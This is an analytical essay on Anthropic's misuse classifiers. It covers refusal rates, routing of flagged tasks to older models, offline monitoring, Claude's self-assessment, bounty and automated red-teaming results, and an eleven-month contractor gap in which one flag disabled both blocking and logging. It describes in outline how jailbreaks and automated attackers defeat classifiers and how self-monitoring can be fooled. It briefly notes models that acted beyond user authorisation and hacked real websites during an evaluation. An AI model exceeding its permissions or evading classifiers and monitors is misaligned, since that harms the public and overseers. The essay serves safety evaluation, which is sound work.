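The 40-fold saving is relative to the single exchange classifier, which the team had introduced itself and which used the most compute of the designs. Relative to the first-generation pair, the saving is about 29-fold. The pair added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude in the 2025 tests, so the new system would add less than 1%. This is a rough estimate because the guarded models were different.

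The refusal rate is being compared with the 0.38 percentage points of a year earlier. But when the same team tested its own version of the first-generation pair on real traffic, that version refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the new architecture, and the two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one. The main gain from the redesign was that the classifier became much cheaper to run, so it can protect more models and products and there is less reason to switch it off.

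Classifiers can also make a product noticeably worse without refusing anything, and the refusal rate doesn't measure this. On its 2026 Fable models, Anthropic sometimes hands a task that a classifier flags to an older model instead of refusing it. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) described how users of Claude Fable 5 thought the model had become less intelligent, but a classifier was actually passing the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5.1, but in figures Anthropic later published, it scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. The loss came from the cyber classifiers rather than the biological ones, and Anthropic attributed it to safeguards against cyberattacks, although the affected tasks had nothing to do with attacks.

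### Monitoring, exemptions and bounties

A classifier that works in real time has to be fast and use little compute. Anthropic also checks conversations after they have finished, when it can use a larger model and take more time. This offline monitoring happens too late to block an answer, but it can show which jailbreaks people are using and how often new ones appear, so that Anthropic can close accounts or retrain the classifiers.

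Monitoring can also find harm that no single conversation reveals. One method is hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. Anthropic gives the example of a click farm, an operation that produces fake online activity. Each request looks ordinary, and the harm is visible only in the pattern across requests. The same applies to someone who spreads a weapons project over months of harmless-looking questions. The monitoring model works from a list of known harms, but it is also instructed to flag clearly harmful use that isn't on the list.

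This kind of monitoring depends on keeping records, but some business customers pay for an arrangement in which Anthropic keeps none. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* on a public test of a system for these customers. The system looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

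Some customers, such as vaccine researchers, need to ask about dangerous biology. Anthropic can exempt them from the real-time classifiers after manually checking that the organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and has good enough information security. Anyone who obtains an exempt customer's access key can also use the model without the classifiers, so the firms that watch for jailbreaks look for leaked keys too, and Anthropic continues to monitor exempt customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* is about a gap in coverage that lasted until April 2026, not these deliberate exemptions.

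In May 2025 Anthropic offered a bug bounty of between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how many questions it worked on and how good the answers were. A skilled tester might need about 50 hours to find a good one, so the top payment came to roughly $520 an hour. Anthropic wanted the bounty to compete with selling the jailbreak, and planned to watch black-market prices to check whether it did. It later raised the maximum to $35,000. Anthropic also runs its monitoring on the testers' conversations, so it can check whether the monitoring detects known attackers.

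In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of automating this work with an internal method that could find at least as many jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal in October, three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological classifiers between April and September. For cyberattacks, Anthropic still invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through a separate programme.

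### Retraining after a jailbreak

When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic's main technique is to have a language model write many variations of it and add them to the classifier's training data. The classifier should then learn to recognise the whole family of attacks, not just the reported one.

To test this, the company took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and split them by date. It generated variations on the older half, trained a classifier on them and tried it on the newer half. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date makes the test more realistic, because a classifier in use has to block attacks written after it was trained. But all the prompts came from one red-teaming exercise, so the newer attacks probably resembled the older ones more than a new technique would.

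Training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took one or two hours. Deploying it could take days, and fixing a jailbreak that exposed a basic design flaw could take months.

Retraining also made the classifier too strict. It wrongly flagged 21.5% of the biology questions in GPQA, which are difficult but harmless, up from 17.9%. Those rates are hundreds of times higher than the rate on ordinary traffic, because ordinary users seldom ask about advanced biology. Biologists are therefore wrongly flagged much more often than the average user. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology would help.

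Anthropic never expected to block every jailbreak. In May 2025 it predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. An attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months would keep losing access, which provides much of the protection. The safeguards protect less against someone who can get everything they need in one afternoon. Anthropic considered such attackers less likely, but admitted it wasn't sure.

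### Self-assessment

In October 2026, Anthropic described a newer form of monitoring in which Claude reviews its own conversations. According to *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the system adds a short hidden instruction after each answer, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

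The method takes little extra computation, for much the same reason as the probes. Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory, so it only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens, whereas an outside monitor would have to read the whole conversation from the beginning. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese press account of the method, puts the extra computation at under 2%. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't affect the rest of the conversation.

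Anthropic trained Claude to do this in two steps. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote example assessments using the full safety rules, and Anthropic trained Claude to imitate them. Anthropic then trained Claude on simulated conversations, rewarding it for getting the format, the type of harm and the priority right.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier with written instructions had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another model, so they don't account for any misuse that both models missed.

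A false-positive rate of 1% is also far too high for blocking. It is twenty times the share of traffic that the real-time classifiers refuse. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, then out of a million conversations, self-assessment would catch 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. People can't read every flagged conversation, so Claude also gives each conversation a priority. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to Anthropic's safety staff.

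The method is also poorly suited to blocking. When Anthropic tested it as a real-time filter, the success rate of attacks fell only from 79% to 54%, because an attacker who sees a block can change the wording and try again. Attackers don't get that feedback when the method runs offline.

Since it came into use in June, self-assessment has found misuse that Anthropic's other tools missed. This included more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by one business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The method also seems to work on types of harm that weren't in its training data. When the researchers removed all examples of fraud from the data, Claude still caught at least 80% of it. Detection also improves with model size. In a comparison of four sizes, the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest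 96%, at the same false-positive rate.

The obvious objection to self-assessment is that Claude is judging itself. If a user has persuaded Claude that a weapons question is part of a novel, Claude may still believe so a moment later when it writes the assessment. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that a small outside classifier may understand less, but the jailbreak hasn't already worked on it. O'Shei would keep independent controls as well, and Anthropic does, adding self-assessment as another layer on top of the classifiers.

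The objection is more serious if the model itself is the problem, because a model that has learned to deceive its users could presumably also deceive the people reading its assessments. Self-assessment does catch some misbehaviour. Claude has reported cases in which it did things as an agent that the user hadn't authorised, but this evidence covers only the cases Claude reported.

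## How well do the misuse classifiers withstand attack?

Skilled testers typically needed tens of hours to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's early classifiers. In the bounty for the redesigned system of late 2025, nobody found one that worked on every question. Government researchers and an automated attacker that Anthropic built have since done better than the bounty participants. The results are hard to compare because Anthropic has changed the classifiers, the questions and sometimes the criteria for passing between tests.

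In the main tests with human attackers, Anthropic gives them eight or ten forbidden questions about weapons and asks for a single strategy that gets all of them answered. A language model grades each answer against a checklist of technical details taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer usually passes if it gets at least half the unguarded model's score.

### The prototype and the public demonstration

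Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their 2025 prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on all ten questions. Of those invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They spent over 3,000 hours in two months, and nobody got all ten questions answered at half the unguarded model's level of detail. When the researchers required about the same detail as the unguarded model gives, the best participant got six answered. The hours are estimated from usage logs, and 3,000 is the cautious end of a range whose central figure was 4,720.

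The prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be usable, so Anthropic never launched it. The researchers tested its more practical successor on 10,000 synthetic attacks, and the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them.

That is a large improvement, but 4.4% of 10,000 is still 440 successful attacks. If the attempts were independent, someone who tried 16 of these attacks would have about an even chance of at least one success. Getting one answer is much less than finding a universal jailbreak, but the average success rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. The attacks were also written in advance, whereas a person can adjust after each refusal.

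Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 13,960 users, of whom 339 got past the first question. Those 339 spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline case, and the other two did not meet its criteria for universality. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

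According to Anthropic's later safeguards report, each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Someone working six or seven hours a day would reach 33 hours on about the fifth day. So the five days without a success are roughly what one would expect if a jailbreak takes a skilled person that long, and they don't suggest the system would have held for much longer.

Two features of the demonstration made the attackers' task easier than it would be in practice. The attackers received an automatic grade for each answer, while a real weapon-maker would have to find out in a laboratory how good it was. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone faced the same target, although in normal use it would have investigated suspicious users and patched weaknesses.

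The successful jailbreaks also made the model less useful. Across the eight questions, the passing answers earned about 69% as many checklist points as the unguarded model's answers, though on one question they scored slightly higher. Anthropic acknowledged that participants tended to move on as soon as an answer passed, so they could probably have scored above 69%.

### The tests before launch

None of these tests used the smaller biological classifiers that Anthropic launched with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the company ran further tests on the version it planned to release.

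Most of these tests were automated. Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of the roughly 10,000 resulting examples. They also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. On two public tests of hazardous biological knowledge, they blocked only 64.6% and 72.3%. Anthropic had not expected the classifiers to block every question, because the tests' creators had left out the most dangerous ones. These results are good evidence that the classifiers could stop known attacks, but weaker evidence that they could stop new ones.

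Anthropic relied on people to find new attacks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a bounty on classifiers that were not yet deployed and were developed to help the company meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. In the safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that this bounty and other red-teaming had found "several" working methods. Most of them produced badly degraded answers, though this varied, and Anthropic had a fix for each. The report does not give the number of participants, hours or successes, so the public evidence is weakest for the system that had to meet the standard on the day of release.

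Anthropic tested in one experiment whether a jailbreak would help a novice. It asked 24 people with scientific training, but none in biology, to spend up to 16 hours writing a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One third had only internet search, one third had a model without safeguards, and one third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both other groups, and the group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only internet search.

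This test measures how much help an attacker gets, which is more relevant than a count of blocked prompts. But it covered only one jailbreak, with eight people in each group. Technical problems also delayed the group using the jailbreak, so Anthropic gave it an extra day. The company warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be equally unhelpful.

### The redesigned systems

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) compared four designs by counting "high-risk" vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered at half the unguarded model's level of detail. They divided the count by the number of queries because testers had put different amounts of effort into each system.

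| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

The rate appears to halve when one classifier reads the prompt and the answer together, and to fall again with the final system, but the counts are too small to confirm either drop.

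Take the first two rows. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If the two designs were equally weak, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier's test, which gives an expected number of 3.7. The chance of finding two or fewer is the sum of the chances of finding none, one and two:

P(X ≤ 2) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.245^k × 0.755^(15−k), for k = 0, 1, 2

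= 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25

So a result at least this favourable to the new design would occur about one time in four even if the design had made no difference. The same calculation gives about one in seven for the final system against the old one, and about one in two against the cascade. The test therefore provides almost no evidence that the final system is harder to break than the cascade. The final system's main proven advantage over the cascade is that it needs less computation.

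Pooling the three newer designs gives a stronger result. All three read the prompt and the answer together, and testers found 8 vulnerabilities in them over 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old design, a split this favourable would occur about one time in 22. This is reasonable evidence that the change helped, but the calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent, and a tester who finds one weakness may then find related ones. Before testing the cascade and the final system, Anthropic also replaced four of the bounty's eight questions and paid less for attacks that worked on only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting such attacks.

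The most serious attacks show a similar pattern. Testers found four jailbreaks that got the old system to answer all eight questions, and reported that these took an average of 27 hours. They found one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, though they did find one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

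Anthropic summarised that last result by saying that no red-teamer had yet discovered a universal jailbreak. Whether that is true depends on how a universal jailbreak is defined. Cunningham and colleagues define it as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, and the one high-risk attack on the final system worked on at least six of eight. Sharma and colleagues had required "the vast majority". The claim is accurate if a jailbreak must work on all eight questions, but someone trying to make a weapon could gain a lot from detailed answers to six.

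### Attacks by outside experts

In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues disclosed that experts working outside the bounty had found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Bounty participants had sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak that answered every question in full detail. The bounty results therefore overstated the cascade's resistance to the best attackers, because they reflected only what participants could do in the time they chose to spend.

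The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have also tested the classifiers by attacking versions of the system. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company gave the testers direct access to the classifiers' scores, which ordinary attackers don't see. This access allows a harsher test than most attackers could mount and helps testers find weaknesses early.

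UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack, built by its researchers, that produced universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's deployed classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the bar in its bounty. The work took months of expert research, and UK AISI pointed out that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist attackers with less skill and time. UK AISI also broke OpenAI's classifier, and both companies developed countermeasures before publication. The result shows that skilled attackers could defeat the classifiers. It is weaker evidence that the novices whom the ASL-3 threshold describes could do so, unless someone passes them a finished jailbreak.

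A less intensive outside test gave more favourable results. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in August, compared leading models using random and expert-guided searches for jailbreaks. Neither search found a universal jailbreak in any domain for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both found many for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the searches could expose a weakly protected model. The expert-guided search found about ten times as many as the random one on Grok and Gemini, which suggests that the attacker's skill matters a great deal and that an even better search might succeed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

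### Automated red-teaming

By 2026, bounty hunters were finding the biological classifiers harder to break. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press account of Anthropic's results, describes one bounty in which testers worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions, and weaker ones for three others.

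Anthropic's automated system, Anvil, runs many copies of Claude in parallel to search for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares Anvil with the April to September bounties. Anthropic used the same eight questions and three generations of deployed classifiers, making 24 combinations. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

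Anvil also did better on universal jailbreaks. According to 智东西, Anthropic compared the two best candidate jailbreaks found by humans in its latest bounty with three from Anvil, and Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case. So Anthropic's January statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its newest system was a poor description of its classifiers by the autumn.

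However, human testers still find types of attack that Anvil misses. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of both sets of attacks into 54 types. Humans and Anvil had both found 30 of these, humans alone had found 18, and Anvil alone had found 6, so a company that relied only on Anvil would have missed a third of the known types. Anvil's own discoveries did score higher, with a median of 0.65 against 0.38. The published comparison also covers only the biological classifiers, although Anthropic's original goal included chemical weapons.

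Anvil is useful for defence. Anthropic can now attack a new classifier for two days before release and train it on the attacks Anvil finds, instead of waiting months for outsiders to find them. But this also means that a capable enough AI model can break the classifiers in two days. Someone who wanted to build a similar attacker would need a strong model that would comply. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards of the Claude model that does the attacking, those safeguards blocked 97% of its sessions, 85% of them at the first request. They offer no protection against an attacker who has a comparably strong model without such safeguards. The attacks also succeeded more often when Anthropic ran Anvil on stronger models, so the classifiers will have to keep improving to remain as robust as they are now.

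Anvil's results on cyberattacks give an idea of how much protection the safeguards still provide. Outside experts tried 22 of 24 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic accepted only two, because in the others the protected model had not done all the work itself. Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first success in each. Completing a task took Anvil up to 28 times as many messages with the safeguards on as with them off. The safeguards don't stop a determined attacker, but they slow one down considerably and create more chances to detect the attack through monitoring.

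### Does fast repair make up for imperfect classifiers?

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic argued that imperfect classifiers satisfy the deployment standard if the company repairs them quickly. A novice attacker would need the model's help for weeks or months, and so would need a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities largely intact. Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic expects that it will notice any that become public and will often fix the classifiers within 1 to 10 days.

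This is the basis for its estimate that an effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If repairs don't overlap, the share of exposed days is

share of days exposed = days to notice and repair a jailbreak / days between new public jailbreaks

If each public jailbreak takes five days to notice and repair, a new one could appear every 25 to 50 days and the estimate would still hold. But some attacks need a new kind of defence, which Anthropic said could take weeks or months. One such attack left unfixed for 60 days would use up the allowance for 300 to 600 days. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how rare these attacks are, and Anthropic had only a few months of testing to judge that from.

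It is also unclear how much protection a low share of exposed days would give. Over an eight-week project, one day in five to ten is still 6 to 11 days of access. An attacker who had to ask a new question after each failed experiment would lose a lot of time, but one who could save up questions would lose much less. Anthropic's main analysis left out the novice who gets a detailed plan in one short session and carries it out without the model.

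Anthropic also can't repair a jailbreak it doesn't know about. It considered attackers who find a jailbreak themselves or buy one privately, and judged both unlikely. It reasoned that an attacker working alone would have to succeed well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists, and that a seller would need customers who never claimed the bounty. This was a fair argument in 2025, when finding a jailbreak took scarce human skill. It is weaker now that software can find one in a day or two, because an attacker with such software wouldn't need to share the jailbreak or buy one.

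Whether the argument satisfies the standard depends on the meaning of "robust to persistent attempts". Anthropic took it to mean identifying the most likely routes to a weapon and placing "significant obstacles" in them. It admitted that other readings were reasonable, including stricter ones, but rejected the idea that the classifiers had to be perfect. The text of the standard supports Anthropic on perfection, because its separate criteria for finding and repairing breaches would be pointless if no breach were allowed. But this rules out only the strictest reading, and the standard may still require more than significant obstacles.

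The red-teaming criterion seems more demanding. It requires tests showing that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get greatly useful help. In May 2025, Anthropic's main evidence was the prototype bounty and the public demonstration, both on classifiers it did not deploy, plus a bounty on the new classifiers for which it gave no figures. In the demonstration, four people had passed all eight questions within a week, while the attacker described in the ASL-3 threshold has money and up to a year. On the public evidence, Anthropic had shown that a universal jailbreak was now hard to find, which is a real change from 2023, when almost anyone could get one. It had not clearly shown that a well-funded attacker was highly unlikely to obtain one. However, the criterion has no pass mark, so there is no specific number that Anthropic failed to meet.

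The criterion on repair requires Anthropic to find and fix breaches before they meaningfully help an attacker. The evidence is fairly good for reported jailbreaks, since Anthropic had shown that it could retrain a classifier within hours and that the retrained classifier caught most later attacks in the same data. Detection is the weak point, and Anthropic can't fix a breach it doesn't know about. The Next Web reported that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the classifiers' blocking and their logging for roughly 50,000 contractors, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer.

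Outsiders have to trust Anthropic on two other criteria. Anthropic kept its detailed threat models internal because they could help attackers, and its account of how models on partners' systems meet the standard because it contains confidential business information. These are good reasons, but the standard calls for a "compelling case" that Anthropic has mapped the threats, and only Anthropic and the people it shows the documents to can judge whether the case is compelling.

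The monitoring criterion requires Anthropic to state in advance what evidence would show that the risk remains acceptable. The estimate of one exposed day in five to ten comes closest to meeting this requirement, but Anthropic presented it as an expectation rather than a limit. The safeguards report lists things to watch, such as public jailbreaks, leaked access keys and black-market prices, but sets no threshold for any of them. If the Responsible Scaling Officer learns of a change that could seriously weaken the argument, the officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Possible responses include stronger classifiers and larger bounties, but Anthropic described these as examples "rather than commitments".

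## Were the classifiers running everywhere they were required?

From May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3, until April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where paid workers talk to Claude and judge its answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms during those eleven months, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), the company's second periodic assessment of the risk from its models.

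### How one setting removed two safeguards

Anthropic finds these workers through outside vendors. The workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. Some feedback work only involves rating a fixed set of answers, which would give an attacker little opportunity to misuse the model. But the vast majority of these workers could ask the model anything in open-ended conversations, The Next Web reported.

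Traffic from the feedback platforms carried a flag, a setting attached to each request, that Anthropic meant only for internal use. Such a setting lets a company's researchers study how a model itself handles a dangerous request without a classifier blocking the request first. But here the flag switched off the classifiers' blocking for tens of thousands of outsiders. It also switched off the logging, so suspicious traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", according to the report.

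The loss of logging probably explains why the gap lasted so long. If only the blocking had failed, Anthropic would still have had a list of conversations the classifiers had flagged for blocking, and someone might have asked why they had gone ahead. With both off, the records looked the same as they would have if nobody had misused the platform. The deployment standard called for layered defences, but these don't help much if a single switch controls two of the layers.

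The workers' training and background might have provided some protection instead, but the vendors did the vetting, and many "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the policy's newer name for the ability to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The classifiers were supposed to stop this kind of novice, but Anthropic conceded in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. Dangerous questions from a red-teamer would have drawn little suspicion, because asking them is part of the job.

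The Next Web reported that the gap ended in April 2026, but not how Anthropic discovered the problem or exactly what it changed. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June, to review the affected conversations. Unless it used an early version of the model, it did the review at least two months after the gap ended.

The same report describes a smaller failure that also involved contractors. A few of them found an exploit that gave them an access key for Claude Mythos Preview, which let them talk to the model without restrictions. In this case Anthropic had logs, and after checking them it judged the risk to be low. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that the contractors were unlikely to have worked on biological weapons, and worried more that someone had used the model's answers to train a rival model.

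### What the review found

For the human feedback platforms, Anthropic had to review the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent during the eleven months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Where the transcripts came from | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure | 757 | 63% |
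| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 32% |
| Neither | 62 | 5% |

Most of the flagged conversations therefore came from people whose work involved asking such questions. The other 62 had no such explanation, though a flag doesn't prove that the writer meant harm or that Claude gave a useful answer. They amount to about one transcript for every two million exchanges. This low rate is fairly good evidence that contractors weren't openly asking for help with biological weapons in large numbers.

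It is weaker evidence that nobody did so at all. Anthropic could set aside the 378 red-teaming transcripts only by assuming that the red-teamers were honest, yet it says in a footnote that an attacker could probably have been hired as one. A malicious red-teamer's questions would look much like an honest one's, so Anthropic would have to look for signs such as a red-teamer who kept returning to one practical problem or went well beyond the assigned task.

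A review of prompts alone can also miss a disguised request. Reconstruction attacks, which hide a forbidden question in fragments, were one reason Anthropic redesigned its live classifiers to read prompts and answers together. Sonnet 5 is much better at understanding text than the early classifiers and might recognise many such tricks, but it would recognise them more easily if it also read the answers.

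The review also probably flagged only fairly blatant cases. It returned just 1,197 transcripts from 133 million exchanges, and many of those came from people deliberately testing the model. In December 2025, Anthropic's newest live system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a rate that would have stopped around 66,000 of the exchanges. The difference doesn't mean that the review missed tens of thousands of dangerous requests, because nearly all of those refusals would have been false positives and contractors' conversations differ from customers'.

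### The changed verdict

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, about nine months into the gap. It rated the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe involving known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low". In August, it raised the February rating to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, called this a "quiet retroactive downgrade", meaning that the safety verdict had become less favourable.

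The description "quiet" is fair, because the change is in a subsection of a 186-page document and most news coverage led with a different rating, for harm from misaligned models, which rose from "very low" to "low". However, Anthropic could have rated only the current risk and left the February verdict alone. By revising that verdict, the company acknowledged that it had been wrong at the time about where its safeguards were running.

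It is hard to tell how large the change is. Mowshowitz pointed out that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions, which makes the conclusion partly a matter of impression. A move from one to the next could mean the estimated risk had doubled or risen tenfold. Anthropic's own wording also varies. Its system card of 30 June described catastrophic risk in this category as "low but still not negligible" and cited its most recent Risk Report for the reasons, although the February rating was "very low". The company may already have been reconsidering, or it may have used the words loosely. The card's summary of chemical and biological risk lists real-time classifiers among the protections and does not mention the gap.

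After closing the gap, Anthropic did not lower its rating of the current risk back to very low. In August it still judged the risk to be low. This may be partly because its models had become more capable since February, but Anthropic was also worried about "similar gaps" it had not found. Mowshowitz thought this was the right thing to worry about. If someone told him they had beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route without classifiers rather than a jailbreak.

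Other failures at Anthropic make this worry more plausible. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of AI misbehaviour out of the company's training data were misconfigured and let the transcripts through for several generations of models before anyone noticed. Mowshowitz also recalled an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access more than 141,000 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only in a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. In both cases staff believed a control was working when it was not, though neither case concerned biological weapons.

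### The limits Anthropic intended

Anthropic also deliberately left some uses uncovered by the classifiers. The first classifiers covered only biological weapons, although Anthropic stated in May 2025 that its measures made it robust to persistent attempts at misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Starting with biology was reasonable, because much of the evidence that Claude Opus 4 might be near the threshold concerned biology. A pathogen can also spread far beyond where it is released, unlike a chemical. Mowshowitz's main concern was biological weapons that could start a pandemic, and he considered chemical attacks a much smaller threat. But the standard made no exception for the other three types. For those, Anthropic's claim still relied on refusal training and general measures such as monitoring.

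The mismatch later shrank, partly because Anthropic built more safeguards and partly because it removed two kinds of weapon from the corresponding threshold in the RSP. By June 2026, it also had classifiers that blocked high-priority chemical weapons content unless the content was "dual-use", meaning it also had peaceful uses. Anthropic monitored chemical risks more broadly. By then, the threshold covered only chemical and biological weapons.

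The exemptions the standard allowed for vetted customers are another deliberate limit. Like the contractor gap, they let some people use Claude without the usual blocking, but the surrounding controls were very different.

| | Exempted customers | Workers on the feedback platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Who vetted them | Anthropic | Outside vendors |
| What the vetting covered | An established relationship, the organisation's legitimacy, its basic security and its record of following the rules | Varied, and often too weak to stop a novice attacker |
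| What was switched off | Certain classifier actions, according to need | All blocking by the biological classifiers, and the logging |
| Monitoring | Continued | Suspicious traffic reached no reviewer |
| Could Anthropic reverse it if it saw misuse? | Yes, it reserved the right to switch the classifiers back on | Only after discovering that they were off |

Exemptions still carry risk, because an employee of a legitimate laboratory can misuse access or lose a key. But Anthropic knows which customers are exempt and can watch them more closely. It could not do this for users of the feedback platforms because it did not know that they were, in effect, exempt.

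Claude also runs on platforms that belong to Anthropic's commercial partners. In May 2025, the company stated that its classifiers were "consistent across environments" and that the rules for exemptions were the same everywhere. It also said that offline monitoring and the response to new jailbreaks covered every platform, with some technical differences. Outsiders have little evidence beyond these assurances, and the gap on the feedback platforms is a reason to want more. That gap began in the same month that Anthropic said its classifiers were consistent, which the company presumably believed. Its confidence was therefore poor evidence about the partners' platforms, though the statement may well have been true of them.

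### Was the standard met?

Anthropic appears not to have met the deployment standard on its human feedback platforms until April 2026. The gap had existed since the first ASL-3 deployment, eleven months earlier. For about nine of those months, the wording in force was the version Anthropic had adopted before releasing Claude Opus 4, so the February 2026 rewrite hardly affects this conclusion.

Anthropic could argue that the standard never named classifiers, so their absence was not automatically a breach. But the company would then need some other protection that did the same job, and the report acknowledges that many vendors' screening could not stop a novice. It could also argue that the platforms counted as internal use, for which the policy required only access controls and monitoring. That argument might hold for Anthropic's own researchers, but it is much less convincing for 50,000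 people vetted by outside companies, and the missing logs would still have undermined the monitoring.

The gap also undercut Anthropic's main argument that imperfect classifiers were good enough. That argument assumed attackers would keep losing access as the company fixed jailbreaks. But a contractor who got past Claude's refusals could have kept using the same method for eleven months, because the classifiers neither blocked it nor reported it to anyone who might fix it.

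The danger was probably smaller than the figures suggest. Very few people try to make such weapons, and an attacker would have had to get hired and then discover that the classifiers were off, which was not public knowledge. The failure was therefore less likely to cause harm, which is a reason to accept a rating of "low". But it doesn't mean that Anthropic met the standard, which required safeguards that worked against the few people who do try.

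The episode can also be read more favourably, as a sign that the duty to publish Risk Reports worked. Anthropic described its failure in detail, including the weak vetting and the possibility that an attacker could have been hired, and revised a verdict that had made it look better. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first, but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it "did not have to disclose". He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would disclose them all. He still faulted Anthropic for how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect.

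The reporting duty led Anthropic to disclose the gap, but there is no sign that it led to the gap's discovery. Anthropic wrote a Risk Report during the gap and concluded that the risk was very low. The public learned of the problem about four months after the classifiers were turned on. If Anthropic had said nothing, outsiders would probably never have known. For this reason, Williams and Freund praised Risk Reports but warned that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

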